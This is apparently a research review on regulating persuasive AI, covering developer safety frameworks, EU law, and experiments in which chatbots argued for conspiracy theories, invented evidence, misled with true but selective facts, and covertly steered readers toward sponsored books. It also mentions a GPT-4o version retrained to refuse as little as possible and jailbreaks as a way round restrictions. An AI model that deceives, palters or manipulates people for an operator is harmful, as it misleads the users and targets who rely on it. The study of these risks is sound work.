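Rules that require a model to be truthful or avoid harmful content depend on someone deciding what is true or harmful. Ball and Hackemann argue that this makes the safeguards dual-use. Alignment methods make a model follow a set of values regardless of who supplies them. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions can also block the history of a massacre, and making the filter more precise makes it more useful to a censor.

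Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter on the model's output caused the switch. El-Sayed's group proposed filters of the same general type to block manipulation.

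A government with this kind of control could require chatbots to argue only for "accurate" claims and then decide which claims are accurate. The rule would limit what the chatbots said and make their propaganda more credible. Barnes similarly thinks there is probably a point after which the people who control persuasive systems could turn any effort to guarantee truthfulness to their own ends. Fact-checkers without such motives can also get things wrong, and she mentions Facebook's removal of posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

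Some people would welcome weak safeguards. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance for freedom. Citizens of a repressive state could use them as they now use VPNs to reach banned websites. On this view, closing the loopholes that help fraudsters would also harm dissidents who rely on them.

Others think the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, and in liberal democracies the courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act limit what companies and officials can do. Ball and Hackemann answer that such limits work only if a state is willing and able to enforce them, and that in the United States the First Amendment may partly protect a company that manipulates its own model. They still want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards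 have already been linked to suicides and would make crime easier. They propose disclosure to independent auditors, standard tests for suppressed information, and competition between models.

Those remedies offer a partial answer for a truth constraint. If outsiders can see which sources a developer relies on and which claims it blocks, they can object when it bends the rule. This works much less well when the state both writes the rule and appoints the auditors.

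### Control by people who mean well

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, asks whether persuasive AI would be worrying if its owners used it only to offer genuine arguments for conclusions they endorsed. He does not expect machines to become vastly more persuasive than humans, because people are fairly good at spotting those who do not have their interests at heart. He also does not think it irrational to change one's mind after hearing a good argument from a machine. A chatbot's summary of the fall of Gaddafi, for example, is better than a talk with an ignorant friend, though it may be worse than a talk with a well-informed one.

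McKenna's main concern is the supply of arguments. He compares persuasive AI to the Sophists, teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece who had a reputation for arguing any side for a fee. A company with an advanced model can produce such "arguers for hire" in enormous numbers. Public debate works best when people encounter a fair sample of the arguments on each side, and McKenna fears that a few companies could determine which arguments people encounter, even if the companies meant well and said nothing false.

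McKenna sees the new danger in the quantity of arguments and the concentration of their supply more than in the power of any one conversation. A truth constraint does little about this danger because it checks claims one at a time, while the distortion is in the overall balance of arguments. Disclosure and limits on reach would do more. Open-weight models cast doubt on his premise that only a few companies can supply the arguments. But if many people can supply them, a few well-meaning developers have less power to enforce good behaviour.

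He also doubts that agreed rules would settle many disputes. Even if everyone accepted that persuasion systems may promote only true conclusions by fair means, people who distrust a new vaccine would still say that a chatbot promoting it broke the rule, so the dispute about the vaccine would extend to the chatbot. The rule could still be right, but a developer who enforces it will have to take sides.

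### Precautions based on what a system could do

If a designer's purpose doesn't reliably predict how a system will be used, it shouldn't determine how carefully the system is handled. Starace and colleagues apply this reasoning to research on deceptive AI. The EU's AI Act bans deceptive systems that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it exempts research and development, and the three researchers want rules to fill that gap. They model their proposal on biosafety levels, which require a laboratory to handle a virus according to what the virus can do to its host, whatever the scientist plans to do with it. They reject stated intent as a test because researchers may misdescribe their aims, and because even honest aims don't predict consequences.

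One scheme scores a deceptive mechanism from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many ethical principles its misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable people. The highest score sets the level, so low scores on other questions cannot offset a serious danger. At level 3, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception while they develop the deception itself. At level 4, they must also notify a regulator and submit to outside security audits. A program that bluffs in a hidden-role game is level 1 because its method works only inside the game. A study of language models that mislead readers about legislation through strategic phrasing, without stating anything false, is level 4.

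But Starace and colleagues leave persuasion out of their scheme. Under their definition, an algorithm persuades if it operates as though the claim it promotes is true, and deceives if it gets someone to accept a false claim without operating as though that claim were true. DebunkBot would therefore fall outside the scheme, while a copy told to spread conspiracy theories it treats as false would fall inside. Because the two differ only by a sentence in their instructions, both would get the same level of precautions if the precautions really depended on capability.

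Applying that standard to persuasion would burden many harmless uses. Biologists can separate a few dangerous viruses from many harmless ones, but almost any advanced language model can argue for a false claim. A regulator who looked only at the model would have to impose the same precautions on nearly all such models, including those that help people write essays. To avoid that, the regulator would have to consider how many people a deployment reaches and how vulnerable they are, which the scheme's scores for scale and vulnerability already measure.

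## The case for controlling access and use instead of the system

Some people think rules should determine who may use a language model, for what purposes, and what happens to people who break the rules. They argue that persuasion is too ordinary an ability to design out of a model, and that how many people a chatbot reaches, and how vulnerable they are, depends on who deploys it and for what. A charity and a fraudster posing as one can both ask for a fundraising letter, and both will get the same moving paragraph about a flooded village. A model that couldn't write that paragraph would be useless to the charity, and nobody can tell from the paragraph where the money will go. The company that hosts the model can at least find out who is paying, what they claim to be doing and how many letters they produce.

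An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* gave two more reasons. Persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and its danger is vaguer than that of a model helping someone make a chemical weapon. Testers can check whether a model helps with each technical step of making a weapon, but they have no comparable list of steps for talking someone into a bad investment.

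### The layers of control

The first layer is the terms of service. They won't deter a fraudster who already ignores the criminal law, but they let a provider close an account without having to prove a crime.

A provider can also check who its customers are before it grants access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe dangers from its models, includes a version of this called "trust-based access", in which the provider argues that a release is safe because the people who get access will not use the model to cause the harm in question. Customer checks suit a small profession with credentials, such as virology, better than they suit persuasion, because nearly everyone has an honest reason to persuade somebody. A check might expose a fake charity, but it would not expose a real company with a dishonest sales script, and the health authority whose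 new director opposed vaccination would pass easily.

Limits on political campaigning restrict requests by their purpose. The provider does not have to judge whether a message is true or manipulative, because even an honest leaflet for a candidate breaks the rule. This makes the rule simpler to apply but denies honest campaigners a useful tool. The purpose can still be hard to establish. A letter in favour of a bus lane might come from a resident or from a lobbying firm that plans to send 5,000 of them under different names. The rule also does nothing about dishonest selling or bad medical advice.

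The fourth layer is monitoring accounts and banning those that break the rules. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard for cases where the model does help with something harmful. Automated systems and human reviewers must then stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. This should work better against a propaganda campaign that needs thousands of messages than against a fraudster who needs only one successful conversation with one victim. OpenAI has disrupted some influence operations this way, but a banned customer can open another account under a different name.

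Reporting duties involve the authorities as well as the provider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, lists ways the company might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, user complaints, and the press. Staff then investigate and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. But a provider can report only what it has noticed, and manipulation rarely looks like an incident. The severe harms the framework covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A scheme that cheated a million people out of $50 each would fall far below both figures.

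### How OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The first version of its Preparedness Framework rated several dangers, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. The company said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so on paper a model could be too persuasive to release. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

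The second version, dated 15 April 2025, tracks only dangers that meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the model's ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the ability that would cause the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
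- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list of dangers but kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without explaining which ones it failed. It also left persuasion off its second list, of dangers that need more research, which includes nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how its models persuade people and affect them emotionally.

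The company also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It cited its work with an industry coalition on content provenance (records of where a picture or video came from) and its support for provenance bills in Florida and California. These records could help expose a forged video of a candidate, but they would do little about a chatbot that everyone already knows is a chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent AI label did not make the chatbot any less persuasive.

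In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the change he was "definitely not okay with". He agreed that society has to deal with many of the milder problems, but he didn't think any public effort could prepare people for a machine that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. The only technical reason he found for the exclusion was the fifth criterion, since the harms of persuasion build up slowly and people can in theory reverse them. He objected that people might not want to reverse them, because they would have been persuaded not to. A model that good could also convince its users that it was not especially persuasive.

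Nobody has shown that such a model exists. The chatbots in the experiments described so far typically moved people by ten or twenty points out of a hundred, far short of being able to convince almost anyone. But Mowshowitz also argues that companies need to track a danger long before it becomes serious, which holds even if extreme persuasion is far off. OpenAI's continuing research may give some warning, but under the new framework the company would not have to delay a release, whatever the results on persuasion.

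Goldman and Kahn collected other criticisms. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. She is probably right about the danger, but testing the model alone would not account for that context either. Her point therefore also supports controls on deployment, such as age limits. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving lower priority to risks just as their models began to approach them.

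### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI (2026) addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets a Californian law on advanced AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference, and lists it beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's older framework remained the basis of its own approach to the most serious risks.

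OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. The document is partly a public summary, so OpenAI may have worked out more in private. Judging by what it has published, the law put manipulation back on the list but did not change how the company deals with it.

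OpenAI is also revising the Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's post from the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the breach and early evidence that a new model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Neither gives much reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

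One of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The document also ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which only OpenAI can set, come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), and the user's instructions. Many of the remaining rules are defaults that operators can override, so a company building a sales agent has a lot of freedom within the fixed rules.

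OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition may protect users, who can leave a chatbot they dislike, but it does much less for targets who are not customers. A voter who receives messages written by a chatbot did not choose the company behind it and cannot switch to a competitor.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The ban on large-scale manipulation therefore remains stated policy, but OpenAI acknowledged in the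 2025 version that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the one for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

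A model that crosses the threshold can still be launched externally, but only after a safety case review in which the company shows in detail how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research, but it did not announce the same for manipulative models. The framework is compatible with access control, since a company could reduce the risk by restricting who may use the model. But unlike monitoring, which starts only after release, the threshold forces a decision beforehand.

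In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the threshold exploratory, the same word OpenAI uses, but Google DeepMind has run nine studies to support it, with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants in tasks such as simulated investment decisions or choices between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

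These studies weaken the argument that nobody can test for manipulation before release. They also show why such testing is difficult. A developer has to test each subject separately, because a model that seems harmless on supplements might do well at selling bad investments. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has used these tests on models including Gemini 3 Pro, but King leaves the results to a separate safety report. In April 2026 the company added lower warning levels to the framework in certain areas, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

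### What European law adds

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as OpenAI did. The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties compulsory for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. While the code was in draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional.

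The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is why OpenAI's governance document has the same four. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Before releasing a model, signatories must work out how such harm could come about, evaluate the model for it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, they must report serious incidents and continue the kind of monitoring that OpenAI prefers. A fraud against one pensioner would normally be too small to count, so it remains a matter for the police and consumer law.

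Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so a company that refuses to sign the Code must still show by other means that it meets its obligations under the Act. The Act's separate ban on certain manipulative systems applies whether manipulation is their purpose or only their effect.

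### What access control depends on

Most of these controls need a provider that hosts the model, can see how people use it and is willing to act. The publisher of an open-weight model has no accounts to check or close when people run the model themselves. Its licence can forbid fraud, but the publisher is unlikely to find out if someone uses the model to commit it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw the model, but people will still have the copies they have already downloaded.

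A provider that hosts its model may still be unable to see what happens to the output. OpenAI acknowledges that when an operator connects its own software to a model, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate user or what that user sees. The company has a little more information, since it can look at payments and the volume of requests. But if a firm asked for 40 friendly sales scripts and had its staff read them over the phone to people with dementia, the provider would see only ordinary copywriting. It could ask more questions and read more conversations, but most of those would belong to honest customers, and OpenAI includes privacy among its red lines.

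A developer's willingness to control access and use is harder to judge from outside. Monitoring costs money, and banning a user means losing a customer. Strict vetting would also conflict with OpenAI's belief in broad access, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the best path for AI.

Competition adds to the pressure to relax safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change publicly and show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. The critic Gary Marcus took this clause as a sign that competition, more than safety, governs the company's decisions. These conditions apply only to the dangers that the framework tracks, which no longer include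 persuasion, so OpenAI could loosen its rules on political campaigning without meeting them.

Access control is weakest when the provider itself is manipulating users. A company that tunes an AI companion to keep lonely people talking will not restrict its own use of the system. A regulator could step in, but it would first need a reason to ask for the company's records.

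## Whether a rule to argue truthfully blocks misuse

Access controls work only if a provider can find out who its customers are and what they intend. A truth constraint doesn't depend on this information because it limits what a system may say to anyone. It could in principle restrain a respectable company with a dishonest sales script as well as an anonymous fraudster.

The most direct evidence on whether a truthfulness rule blocks misuse comes from four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues with 3,996 American adults. The first version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported three experiments. The current version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth and revises some of the results.

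### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination or a faked Moon landing. A language model checked that their answers sounded ambivalent, and the researchers kept only people who rated their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory (debunking) or for it (bunking). Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that what they read might not be accurate.

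Participants typically sent four or five messages, about 120 words in all, and the standard model wrote about 1,250 words in reply. The model's bunking instruction was to build the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped. The debunking instruction was the same with the aim reversed.

Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One used a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to refuse as little as possible. Another used the model as OpenAI supplied it. To test the truth constraint, the researchers used the supplied model but withdrew its permission to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments.

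| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | Bunking effect divided by debunking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.12 |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.92 |
| Standard with truth constraint | 818 | 4.55 | 10.98 | 0.41 |

A ratio of 1 means the system serves both sides equally well, which is what Alexander meant by a symmetric weapon. The standard model came close to that, and OpenAI's safeguards did nothing to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. The truth constraint reduced the bunkers' persuasive effect by about 7 points and the debunkers' by about 2, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. This is very close to the result that supporters of design constraints hope for.

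Without the constraint, participants showed little sign of noticing anything wrong. They rated the bunking chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking one, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. However, very large changes of belief were more common after debunking.

Comparisons between rows of the table are weaker than comparisons within a row. The experiments randomly assigned people to bunking or debunking, but the constrained and unconstrained models talked to different samples at different times. People in the constrained experiment were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the other two. The researchers did not preregister the constrained experiment separately, so they label all its results exploratory. They also told the model to be truthful and stopped inviting it to lie at the same time, so the effects of these two changes can't be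 separated.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something harmless. If answering the question a second time lowered belief by 1 point, the true effects under the constraint would be 5.55 points for raising belief and 9.98 for debunking, and the ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.41. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but debunking would still have a much larger effect with an error of that size.

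### Two reasons why bunking became weaker

Under the truth constraint, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Few of these seem to have been simple refusals. The researchers read 60 of them for the first version of the paper and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then produced accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In that version's analysis, these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, about as much as deliberate debunking.

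The model's arguments were also less effective when it did keep to its side. A rough calculation separates the two causes. If c is the average rise in belief when the model argued for the theory as instructed, then

0.852 × c − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which gives a c of about 7.8 points. The standard model managed 11.9, so weaker arguments account for about 4.1 points of the fall. The conversations in which the model refused or changed sides account for the other 3.3. (This treats the standard model as if it had always complied, and it combines figures from two versions of the paper.) The first version describes the loss among compliant conversations as a 67% reduction relative to the standard model, but its other figures imply that about 67% of the effect remained.

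The difference matters because some misusers can discard the failures. A company whose chatbot talks to customers live can't take back a conversation where it argued for the other side, so the lower average applies. But a propagandist who generates posts or letters can read them first and send only the ones that suit him. For him the relevant ratio is closer to 7.8 divided by 10.98, or about 0.71.

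That figure may slightly overstate a misuser's success, since the model probably kept to its assigned side more often on theories with plenty of suggestive evidence. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing the compliant bunking conversations with debunking conversations on which the model would also have agreed to bunk. Debunking still led by 3.2 points, so truth had an advantage even when the model cooperated, though a much smaller one than in the headline figures.

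Chatbots also abandoned false positions in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where nobody had told them to be truthful. Models gave up their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where it was wrong, and in only one of 1,467 where it was right. Some falsehoods are hard to defend coherently once the listener starts checking the arithmetic. Almost half of the concessions came from a single puzzle about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The correct answer is day 9, and models told to defend day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

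It would be risky to rely on these concessions. Most of those conversations used GPT-4.5. When the researchers switched to GPT-5 and dropped the puzzles that had produced the most concessions, the model did not concede once in 702 conversations. GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its wrong-answer conversations on the remaining questions. Jones and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 is better at following instructions, which is usually good but here makes it more reliable at arguing for a dishonest operator.

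### True claims and false conclusions

The constraint made the chatbot more accurate. An AI fact-checker scored each factual claim from 0 to 100. In the first version of the paper, the average score for bunking claims was 77 with the standard model and 90 under the constraint, while the average for debunking claims was 89 and 91, respectively. People still believed the conspiracy theories more after the constrained chatbot argued for them.

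The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot paltered, meaning it misled people with true statements. A chatbot arguing that the Moon landings were faked can truthfully say that NASA erased the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, while leaving out that good copies survive and that laboratories around the world have studied the Moon rocks. A fact-checker who checks each statement in the reply will find no errors.

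In Wojtowicz's notation, R is the set of facts the speaker selects and F is all the relevant facts that are known. A truth constraint requires every fact in R to be true, but it allows π(E | R), the listener's confidence in the conclusion E after hearing R, to be far from π(E | F), the confidence she would have after hearing all of F.

Those two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a listener thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and there are ten relevant, independent facts. Three are each twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true, and the other seven are each twice as likely if it is false. Hearing all ten multiplies her odds by 2³/2⁷, or one sixteenth, and leaves her about 6% confident in the theory. If she hears only the three that favor it, her odds rise to eight to one and she is about 89% confident. She could protect herself by asking what the speaker left out, but she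 would first have to suspect that something was missing.

The model did not need to lie to raise belief, even when it was free to do so. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points with safeguards removed, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 under the truthfulness constraint.

Jones and colleagues also looked for paltering, and found that persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 1.4% of conversations. But their chatbots were free to lie and could mix falsehoods with half-truths. A model forbidden to lie can still use half-truths, so this finding is compatible with Costello's result.

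Jones and colleagues also give two reasons to worry about a shift from lies to half-truths. When they analysed several tactics together, only flattery and misleading statements were correlated with successful persuasion, though the link may not be causal. Human judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers who want to detect half-truths would therefore be training their classifiers on labels that people often disagree about.

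### Requiring the whole truth

An obvious improvement would be to require a system to present all the important facts. In the example with ten facts, that rule would completely stop the misleading speaker without restricting an honest one. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested something close to this. In each of its 160 scenarios, someone faces a decision, such as choosing a pension fund, and there are six facts to consider, three in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular choice but did not ask for deception.

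Models given an institutional goal still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe everything in friendlier terms. All twelve models shifted their wording in the institution's favour.

In one scenario, a family is choosing a health insurance plan that could cost them up to $8,900 a year. The neutral summary warned that costs were unpredictable because the limit was high and the plan didn't cover care outside its network. The summary written for an enrolment specialist called the limit "just $8,900" and the plan predictable. It also said the narrow network kept premiums low, although none of the six facts mentioned premiums.

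Giannouris and colleagues had two people compare pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. They judged the goal-directed summary more misleading 56% of the time among the pairs with the largest measured distortion, and 14% of the time among those with the smallest. The measure therefore seems to capture something readers recognise, though even in the most distorted pairs the readers often saw nothing unwarranted.

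The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and almost absent in legal ones, perhaps because models learn caution from legal writing. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently better.

Giannouris and colleagues told two small open-weight models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify its practical importance. This extra instruction greatly reduced the distortion on most measures but did not eliminate it. The result suggests that a developer could usefully add a rule requiring balance to one requiring accuracy, but nobody has yet tested whether a balance rule makes a bunking chatbot less persuasive to real people.

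A rule of balance would also require more judgement. A developer enforcing accuracy has to decide whether a claim is true, while one enforcing balance also has to decide which facts matter and how much space each deserves. On a disputed subject, those decisions largely settle the dispute. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI honesty, also warns that political interests could capture the power to decide what is true. It therefore favours rules against egregious untruths over rules that make AI systems conform. Such a narrow rule carries less risk of censorship, but it permits nearly all paltering.

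### What newer models did

In the fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four more recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4. All four had their developers' normal safeguards and the original instruction, which allowed them to invent evidence.

The most striking difference was in the attempt rate, the share of requests to persuade on which a model tries to do so instead of refusing. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, while the other three models complied in 88% to 97% of cases. Averaged over the four models, truth had no consistent advantage.

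GPT-5.2's refusal shows that a developer can make a powerful model decline this kind of work, even when the operator explicitly asks for it. OpenAI's older GPT-4o complied with the same request, so the change probably reflects how the company trained the newer model. But the protection depends on which company's model the operator picks, and three out of four would have done the work.

The fourth experiment did not include a truth constraint, so all the evidence that the constraint works comes from GPT-4o. A newer model might follow the instruction more strictly and lie less, but it might also be better at finding true facts that mislead. There is a hint of this in Jones and colleagues' data, where GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Both models made false statements in nearly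 all of these conversations.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are automated, and most use another language model as the target or the judge. The tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

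Part of the reason was that more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion. They conclude that such scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. GPT-5.2's record on conspiracy theories is mainly evidence of unwillingness, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave on another subject or with its refusals trained away.

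### Posts and corrections

In the fourth experiment, the researchers also tested whether people would spread what they had come to believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers subtracted 50 from the stance and multiplied the result by the likelihood of sharing, so a post with a stance of 80 and a 50% chance of being shared scores 30 × 0.5 = 15.

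Debunking had a large effect on these posts and bunking had little. People who had moved towards a conspiracy theory did not become much keener to promote it in public. If this holds outside the laboratory, false beliefs that a chatbot plants will spread less than the corrections it makes, which would limit the damage from propaganda campaigns. But the posts were imaginary, and less sharing would not prevent private harm, such as when someone becomes ill because they stopped taking a medicine after talking to a chatbot.

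Corrections worked well too. After a bunking conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the original persuader's instructions and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than at the start of the study.

This is close to the best correction anyone could arrange, because it came within minutes from a system that had exact information about what the target had heard and why. A real victim would first have to learn that there was something to correct. If the persuader had misled them with mostly true statements, there would be few false claims to rebut, and the corrector would have to supply the missing context instead. The experiments also cannot show how long a belief planted by a chatbot lasts, because ethics required the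 researchers to correct all participants before they left. The belief changes from DebunkBot lasted at least two months, and there is no obvious reason to assume that false beliefs fade faster.

### Whose minds were open

The participants were undecided by design, which probably makes the advantage of truth look smaller than it would be among people with firm, correct beliefs. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of arguing for the right answer was about 1 percentage point when the listener was 50% confident, but about 17 points at 90%. This advantage came almost entirely from people who were right to begin with, because they were much harder to mislead when they were more confident.

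Most people are confident that the Moon landings happened, so a bunking chatbot would persuade them less easily than it persuaded the people in these experiments. But a misuser can target the undecided, whose votes, purchases and medical decisions are easiest to change. In the first three experiments, debunking also generally worked less well relative to bunking on people who were already inclined to believe in conspiracies, so an average ratio overstates the protection for them.

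Participants chose which theories to discuss, and a common choice was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many scientists consider an open question. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to raise someone's confidence in that theory from 50 to 55 may not have misled them. Some of the 4.55 points that remained under the truth constraint could therefore be legitimate persuasion, which the experiments don't separate from the rest.

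A truth constraint should work best where the factual record is full, as it is for the Moon landings. In the first hours after a shooting or an explosion, there are few established facts for a false story to contradict. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even at that stage. It suggests that a chatbot may be able to do this without clear counter-evidence, by pointing out how little evidence supports the theory or by encouraging critical thinking. This helps honest persuaders, but a dishonest one under a truth constraint could still do much to mislead people by raising questions that nobody has answered yet.

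### Who imposes the rule

In the constrained experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues wrote both the persuasive aim and the rule to argue truthfully in one instruction. A misuser who controls the instructions would leave the rule out, so the researchers describe the rule as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined misusers.

The result is more relevant to a system in which the developer imposes the rule and the operator chooses the aim, such as the vaccination chatbot after the hostile director took over. The experiment suggests that the director's campaign would lose perhaps a third to two thirds of its effect, depending on whether the staff could filter out the conversations in which the chatbot changed sides. This is only a guess, since people may hold views about vaccines more or less firmly than views about the Kennedy assassination. It also assumes that the staff had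 not already selected true facts to mislead people with, since the model in the experiment had to find its own.

### Persuasion with nothing to check

All of this concerns claims that are true or false, but much persuasion is about something else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Among people using a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those using a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% did.

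The chatbot's words made the difference. When it only listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the others, but the chatbot could still make them sound right for the person asking. A truth constraint would stop it from inventing a prize or a plot, but not from saying that a novel is gripping or would suit someone who likes slow, atmospheric mysteries.

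The experiment tested five models, including GPT-5.2, and found no significant differences in how well they steered people. The model that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories appeared to be as good at selling as the others. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, its success rate fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could identify the books it had been promoting.

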